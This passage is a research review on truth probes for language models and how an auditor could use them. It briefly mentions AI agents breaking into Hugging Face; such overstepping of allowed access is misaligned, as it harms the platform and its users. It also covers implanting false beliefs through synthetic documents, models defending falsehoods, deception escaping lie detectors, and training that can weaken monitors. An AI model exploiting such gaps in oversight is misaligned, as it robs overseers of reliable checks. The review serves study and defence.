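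The probe gave similar results for the prompted and document-trained models, but the models behaved quite differently when challenged. Both kinds of model used the false facts in practical tasks and in rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature. Slocum and colleagues then told the models to reason from first principles, or had Claude argue against the false claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the document-trained models mostly defended it. Editing rarely produced a belief that carried over to related questions.

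Up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking also had almost no effect on the beliefs that documents had implanted in Qwen3-32B. The blatant falsehoods were less stable. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to critique a text that stated it.

In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any linear probe could tell the implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

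These probes picked out most of the false implants. They missed all the false events from after the model's cutoff and three of the five from before it, which were the most plausible claims. The model was smaller and had many implants, so the stricter test may not be the only reason the result differs from the standard probe's.

A successful detection also doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the stricter probes responded partly to how normal or hypothetical a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

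### What one probe would miss

An auditor who compared the cake model's answer with a standard probe's output would find no conflict, since both would treat 450°F as correct. Refitting the probe on general facts wouldn't help, because Slocum and colleagues got their result with a probe fitted that way. The stricter probe needs correctly labeled examples of implanted falsehoods, which an auditor wouldn't have without knowing what the developer implanted.

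Coherence checks might expose a shallowly implanted claim if the model's answers about related facts stayed the same. They are less promising for claims implanted through synthetic documents, which also changed the models' answers about causes and consequences. In that case, the auditor would need reliable outside evidence about the claim itself. Challenging the model is also worthwhile, because it separated the prompted models from the document-trained ones when the standard probe did not. But a model may defend a false claim under pressure, so this measures how firmly the model holds the claim, not whether the claim is true.

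### When invented things start to look real

Implanting one belief can also disturb the truth signal for unrelated statements. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained models on synthetic documents to give them four unusual behaviours, including self-promotion. They then tested whether the models still separated real things, such as penicillin, from made-up ones that the documents never mentioned, such as a drug called tavoxidine.

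They measured this in two ways. First, they asked whether each thing was real or fictional and recorded the probability of "real". Second, they took truth probes trained on ordinary facts and applied them to statements that the thing exists. The table gives the average score for real things minus the average for made-up ones, in percentage points.

| Model and training | Gap in answers | Gap in probe scores |
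|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unchanged | 87.4 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on documents | 31.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unchanged | 78.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on documents | 22.6 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 66.1 | 20.7 |

The researchers' partial remedy is grafting, in which they run the document training on an earlier version of the model, before it learned to act as an assistant, and add the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. Training the finished assistant directly, the usual method, raised Qwen's probability that Harry Potter is real from 1% to 55%, compared with 25% for grafting.

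The document training also made probes fitted beforehand worse at separating real things from fictional or made-up ones. On Qwen, their AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. On Llama it fell only to 0.82, so the damage varies considerably between models. Made-up things also became more credible in a single run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters.

This matters for an audit of "neither" statements, which depends on the model separating invented subjects from real ones. Training a model on documents that never mention Staakess could still make a claim about Staakess look more like an ordinary fact. In one test, marking each document with a special tag removed much of this drift but also weakened the intended behaviour. Slocum and colleagues used such a tag, so their models may have drifted less.

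### Training a model to keep its first choice

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied stability with a guessing game. A model received ten numbers between 0 and 99, secretly chose one, and answered another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers asked the model which number it had chosen, using a copy of the dialogue so that the reply never entered the main game.

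They call this side question a probe, but it is an output method because it records the model's next-token probabilities for the ten options, not its activations. The study's "internal beliefs" are therefore answers that the other player doesn't see.

The main measure, the drift rate, is the number of times the model's stated choice changed, divided by the number of turns. GPT-4o had a drift rate of 43.4%, yet a judge model found no contradictions in its visible answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 drifted at a similar rate, 38.5%, but contradicted itself in 81.0% of dialogues. (The paper's formula for the second measure counts dialogues without violations, but its discussion treats high values as bad, so these figures are almost certainly rates of contradiction.)

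If the model's number drifts without contradicting the earlier answers, the model may never have settled on one. The number appears nowhere in the dialogue, so at each side question the model may pick again from the numbers that still fit those answers. Luo and colleagues report that the models could keep to a target when the text stated it.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B on 1,009 dialogues without visible contradictions, using this loss:

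loss = sum over turns of [α × KL(current choice ‖ first choice) + β × answer loss]

The Kullback–Leibler term compares the current probabilities for the ten numbers with those from the first side question, and is zero when they match. The answer loss is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the side-branch answers in the training data. The constants α and β set the weight of each term.

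| Training | Drift rate | Dialogues with any drift | Dialogues with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Answer loss only | 31.6% | 76.2% | 14.3% |
| KL term only | 14.0% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Both | 14.5% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Tying the model to its first choice made it change its choice much less often but had no effect on contradictions. The answer loss removed most of the contradictions but barely changed the drift rate. Training can therefore improve stability without improving coherence, or coherence without improving stability.

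The KL term can penalise a model for being coherent. Suppose that, when asked the first side question, the model gives 35 a probability of 0.7 and 80 a probability of 0.3. It then answers "yes" when the other player asks whether its number is above 50. Only 80 now fits, but moving all the probability to 80 adds 1.20 to the KL term, whereas keeping the original probabilities adds nothing. This may be one reason the contradictions persisted. The term makes more sense if the model has settled on a single number before the first question.

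Like coherence training on outputs, this experiment leaves open whether anything changed in the activations. Nobody read them before or after the training.

### Probes as a source of reward

Other researchers use the internal signal to guide training, because a reward based on text alone can favour answers that only look truthful, and checking every claim takes a lot of work.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applied this to factual errors in long answers from Gemma-3-12B. One probe located the factual claims in an answer, and another estimated whether each was false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each claim that the second probe flagged. Further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores formed part of the reward. The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. During training, the reward probes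 took activations from an unchanged copy of the original model as input.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims, but training the model accounts directly for only a small part of it:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text improve what follows | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the false claims they address | 13 |

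The last two sources require the probes to keep running when people use the model. The headline figure also relies on generating 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and using the reward probes to choose among them. Rewards from the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

Side effects were small in most tests. The trained model made about as many claims as before, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. Its score on the MMLU exam benchmark fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and repeated or severe corrections within a text occasionally made the rest of it break down. The evaluation reused most of the pipeline that had produced the training labels, so a shared error in Gemini's judgements could have inflated the gains, although the researchers checked examples by hand.

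*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes for dishonesty as the only alignment signal, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. For instance, when a user demanded an article proving that *T. rex* never existed, the trained model disputed the premise instead of inventing evidence.

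The models retained their general abilities, and their honest answers stayed coherent. The same method had worse side effects when the researchers used it to reduce harmful answers. The models rarely refused openly and often produced disrupted text or reinterpreted the request as harmless. A probe can mark a response as bad without specifying what a good one would look like.

Cundy and Gleave proposed a less direct approach in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), using the probe only to choose which training examples to check carefully. A reliable but expensive labeller reviews the responses the probe flags, and a cheap one handles the rest. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated labellers on Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters, much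 larger than those in most probe studies. With a probe set to catch 99% of lies, the share of responses that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

The main drawback was false alarms. In Qwen models, a probe trained on a different dataset and set to catch 90% of lies flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. Training also affected style, and the smallest Qwen model began nearly every response with "Unfortunately". Hollinsworth and colleagues count a response as deceptive only if it conflicts with information in the prompt, so these results don't show that the method corrects false beliefs about the world.

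### Why audit probes should stay out of training

Optimising a model against a probe can make the probe's readings less trustworthy. An auditor should therefore use probes that played no part in training, whether as a reward, a source of labels or a way to choose between versions of a model. The last use is easy to overlook. If a developer trains ten versions and releases the one with the best audit score, the audit probe has influenced the result even though it never supplied a reward.

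In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new linear probes for dishonesty still had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 after training, almost the same as before. This counts against the view, which the paper attributes to Zvi Mowshowitz, that developers should never train on interpretability signals because they would lose their means of checking the model. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) similarly concludes that probes can remain useful monitors under some training methods, or if researchers retrain them.

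Auditors still need a separate probe despite these two results. The new dishonesty probes got those scores on the same kind of data that guided the training, which is an easier test than unfamiliar material. Cundy and Gleave are open to using lie detectors in training, but they still recommend additional monitoring that plays no part in it. In practice, the auditor would keep a private set of labelled statements on different subjects and use it to fit new probes to the finished model.

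Keeping the probe separate protects the audit only from optimisation against that probe. Slocum and colleagues' standard probe was not used in training, yet it labelled most of the implanted falsehoods as true. The private set should therefore include claims that the auditor has checked against outside sources, especially on subjects where the developer has trained the model on synthetic documents.

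## What stands between a truth probe and a usable audit?

Suppose a hospital plans to use a language model to answer questions about medicines, and an auditor must check whether the model's truth values contradict one another. The auditor has to choose the claims, obtain activations, settle on a layer and a probe, set an alarm threshold, test the probe on controls, interpret the alarms and publish the results. Each step can fail for technical reasons. Obtaining activations and publishing results also depend on what the developer allows.

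### Choosing the claims

In the simplest design, the auditor writes 10,000 statements, pairs each with its negation, and raises an alarm whenever the probe gives both the same label. Ambiguous statements will cause alarms that have little to do with the model. Dies and colleagues looked for patterns among the true statements whose label changed in their stability tests, which alter what else counts as true. One pattern was ambiguous names, such as Lima, which could mean the city in Peru or the one in Ohio. Another was medical claims, such as whether morphine treats colic, that depend on an unstated detail. Each pattern appeared in 10 of 21 models, although the analysis was exploratory and Claude drafted the themes before the researchers reviewed them.

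If the test includes ambiguous claims, their wording will cause some of the measured incoherence, but removing them all will make the model look more consistent than its users find it. A reasonable compromise is to mark these claims before the test and score them separately.

The hospital's staff would also read whole paragraphs, not isolated statements. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes for such text in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, and their work is among the closest to practical use. The probes score every token as the model writes it and flag invented details such as names, dates and citations. A name has a clear beginning and end, so a probe can flag it at once, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence. But many medical errors wrongly connect two real things. For example, "Zolpidem is indicated for the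 treatment of angina" is false but contains no invented name. Obeso and colleagues name such errors as the main limit of their method, though their probes sometimes catch them.

### Getting the activations

What an auditor can test depends on what the developer provides:

| Access | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Contradictions among stated answers and stated probabilities |
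| Token probabilities | Margins between "yes" and "no", and the spread over next tokens |
| Activations | Truth probes, and whether they agree with the answers |
| Changes to activations or weights | Whether the model uses the direction that a probe finds |

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) used "black-box" for access that only lets auditors query a model and see its outputs, "grey-box" for partial access to its workings, and "white-box" for full access. In the voluntary outside audits of leading closed models that were publicly known as of January 2024, auditors had only black-box access and some documentation. Casper and colleagues warned that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

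*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, partly because the results show how the system would behave in practice. A probe can't guarantee this, since the signal it reads may never affect an answer. An auditor with access to the model's activations therefore still needs to ask it questions.

Probing also requires less than full white-box access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify hidden activations as grey-box access and point out that developers can offer some internal tools through an interface without handing over the weights.

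In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies by four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters and measured how much greater access to the models helped. They first gave the probes only the reply, then added the word probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. Only the first hidden layer they added was crucial. Extra training data and larger probes helped modestly. On kinds of lie missing from the training data, larger probes helped, but adding layers did not always help.

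An auditor could therefore ask for access to a single layer, which a developer may find easier to grant. But the layer nearest the output may be a poor choice for reading truth values, as it was for OPT-6.7b in Azaria and Mitchell's experiments.

### Does anyone have to grant this access?

Neither of the two main voluntary frameworks appears to guarantee auditors access to a model's activations. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are asked to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that the code doesn't define this in practical terms. They suggest interpreting what the code calls "the state of the art" as grey-box access. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House document on AI safety, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's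 *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The article includes no mention of a right to inspect a model's internals.

Goyal and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents". They say the law's definition was too narrow to cover the 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Auditors' access can be limited even after a serious failure. Three outside researchers investigating that breach spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

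In practice, access depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It cites US and British government institutes and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, as examples of evaluators who have received deeper access. The most extensive arrangement reported so far is Anthropic's with METR. In Reuters' account, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data or the model's architecture. Reuters does not report whether METR can read activations.

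Keeping a model's architecture secret could hinder probing, because the length of an activation vector reveals the model's width. The developer could avoid revealing it by running the auditor's probe itself and returning only the scores, but the auditor would then have to trust that the scores came from the right model and text. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers to study a related form of cheating, in which the developer answers a query with the response to a different input. Access to hidden layers was decisive for detecting this cheating, and a developer that returned only scores would withhold that access.

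An auditor who can't access a closed model's activations can still run its text through an open model and probe the open model's activations. In Obeso and colleagues' tests on five open models, probes detected invented details in other models' answers nearly as well as in their own model's, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. This method can find factual errors, but it can't show whether the closed model's answers conflict with what it internally represents as true, because it measures how the open model represents the text. The probes also did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model lacked the knowledge to recognise correct details.

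Auditors may also have little time to fit and test their probes. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Fixing the layer and the probe

An auditor who tries four kinds of probe on 80 layers gets 320 results, and can probably find both an alarming one and a reassuring one. The auditor should therefore choose the layer and probe before running the test. For each model and topic, Dies and colleagues used the layer that had best separated true statements from the rest in earlier work, and kept it the same throughout their stability tests. They repeated the analysis on the two layers on either side and with a mean-difference probe, and got broadly similar results. The earlier work used the same collection of true and false statements, so an auditor should go further and choose the layer using claims that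 won't appear in the test.

The training text also has to resemble the text under audit. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and that adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. Long answers are therefore more useful for training, but they are harder to label.

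Some probes alter the model they read. Obeso and colleagues' most accurate version adds small trainable adjustments, called LoRA adapters, to the layers before the probe. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.87 for a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, and 0.71 for semantic entropy. The adapters may be worth having in a live warning system, but in an audit the probe would read truth values from a model slightly different from the one the hospital will use. Penalising changes in the model's output during training kept those changes very small in an 8-billion-parameter model, but the activations may still change.

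### How many alarms are right?

Suppose the model handles 2% of the hospital's 10,000 statements incoherently. The auditor's detector flags 90% of the incoherent cases (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the coherent ones alone (its specificity). It correctly flags 180 of the 200 incoherent cases, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 false alarms. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%, are correct.

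The same detector does much better when the fault is common:

| Statements handled incoherently | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

AUROC doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on how common the fault is. Many probe studies also test on roughly equal numbers of true and false statements, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well a probe would find rare faults. At a fault rate of 2%, the detector would need a specificity of about 98.2% for half its alarms to be right.

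Even a 5% false-alarm rate is hard to reach when an alarm depends on two probe readings. If the model is perfectly coherent but the probe mislabels 6.1% of statements at random, it will give a statement and its negation the same label in about 11.5% of pairs. The TTPD probe had this error rate on unfamiliar topics in LLaMA3-8B. To keep false contradictions down to 5% of pairs, the probe would have to label about 97.4% of individual statements correctly. Adding paraphrases gives the auditor more chances to catch real contradictions but also to raise false alarms.

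Obeso and colleagues' results allow the same calculation with measured detection rates. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their best probe caught 72% of the invented details at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 2% of 10,000 details were invented, the probe would raise about 145 correct alarms and 980 false ones, so 13% of its alarms would be correct. They chose their test prompts to produce many errors, and if 20% of the details were invented, 64% of the alarms would be correct. False alarms also accumulate within an answer. If an answer contains 30 correct details and the probe's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%.

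Obeso and colleagues also tried using a probe to stop answers. On a set of short factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping whenever a token's score was too high improved accuracy, but reducing the errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for production use. A linear probe adds almost nothing to the computation the model already does, so running one is not the obstacle. Labelling the training data is the expensive part, and they used a strong language model with web search to do it.

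The share of flagged statements is also a poor estimate of how common the fault is. The hospital's auditor flagged 6.7% of the statements, more than three times the true rate. With known error rates, the auditor can correct for this:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. Assuming 6% instead of 5% would give 0.8%, and assuming 4% would give 3.1%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 control statements.

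### Testing the controls

Those 1,800 controls should be settled claims about medicines that the model handles coherently, in the same format as the audit, because the false-alarm rate on claims about cities or synonyms may be quite different. The game with allies and rivals showed that some controls also need a true answer that differs from the expected one.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the auditor needs cases in which the model's truth values are known to conflict. A web search can help show that a name is invented, but no outside source records what a model internally treats as true. The auditor could train a copy of the model on documents that implant a claim but leave the truth values of its consequences unchanged, then check whether the detector finds the conflict. This would measure sensitivity to implanted conflicts, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

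Dies and colleagues retrained their probe with invented statements labelled true and, as a different kind of control, with random activations labelled true that matched the overall statistics of real activations. An effect that also appears with random activations can't come from the content of the statements. A simpler comparison is to ask the model directly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that common probing methods sometimes do worse than a plain prompt, and an auditor who finds this has little reason to trust the probe over the model's answers.

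The labels need checking too. Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Their labelling system caught 80.6% of them but also rejected 15.8% of the unchanged details. A human agreed with the system on 84% of a separate sample of 50. If an auditor used such a system to review the 145 correct and 980 false alarms above, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, it would confirm about 117 of the correct alarms and 155 of the false ones. More than half of the confirmed alarms would still be false, so people would have to check them against reliable sources.

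### Interpreting the alarms

A second probe can help sort true alarms from false ones if the two probes make different mistakes. If the second had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, both would flag 162 of the incoherent statements and only about 25 of the others, so 87% of the shared alarms would be correct. But two probes trained on the same activations and labels won't make independent mistakes. If they rely on the same confound, the second will repeat the first one's false alarms.

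Different methods can also give very different results for the same model. When Dies and colleagues changed which other statements counted as true and retrained their main probe, the typical share of true statements that were no longer labelled true stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicine and 8% for word definitions. When they put 100 invented statements in the prompt and asked the model for its verdict, the share was around half or more for cities and word definitions.

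In the first test, the researchers relabel the probe's training data and leave the model's activations unchanged. In the second, the model reads new text before it answers. An auditor could call the model stable based on the probe result alone, or unstable based on the prompted result alone, and neither result can be used as an error rate for the other test. The prompted result is more relevant to the hospital, because its staff will type text into the model and will never retrain a probe.

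Most truth-probe studies have used open models of up to about 72 billion parameters, so their results don't give an auditor an error rate for a closed frontier model. Comparisons of model sizes have given conflicting results, so the auditor has to measure the error rates again on the model under audit. Even then, it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings beyond the test, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR.

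### Reporting

Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit unless they know what access and methods the auditor had. Goyal and colleagues mention an existing proposal for "audit cards", which would record the access as part of a standard description. For a probe audit, the minimum should also include the details that can change the result. Here is how the hospital's auditor might fill it in, with invented figures:

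| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 on medicines, each with its negation; 600 marked ambiguous in advance and scored separately |
| Access | Activations from one layer, supplied by the developer; no changes to the model |
| Probe and layer | Three-way linear probe on layer 40 of 80, fixed before the test |
| Controls | 1,800 settled medical claims; random activations; the same questions put to the model |
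| Error rates | Specificity 95%, give or take one point; sensitivity 90%, measured on implanted conflicts only |
| Alarms | 670, of which reviewers confirmed 180; estimated rate of incoherence 2% |
| Second probe | 640 alarms, 410 of them shared with the first |
| Limits | Whatever the developer withheld or removed from the published version |

The number of confirmed alarms matters more than the total number. The auditor should also have reviewers check a random sample of the statements that raised no alarm, although this will rarely find many missed cases. With 20 missed cases among 9,330 statements, a sample of 500 would contain about one.

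Developers may object to some of these entries. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under Anthropic's later agreement with METR, the company can't veto findings about risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

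A company could reasonably treat the number of layers as confidential. The auditor could then report the probed layer's relative depth, such as halfway through the model, with little loss of information. Removing the error rates would make the report much less useful, because readers couldn't tell whether 670 alarms included hundreds of contradictions or almost none.
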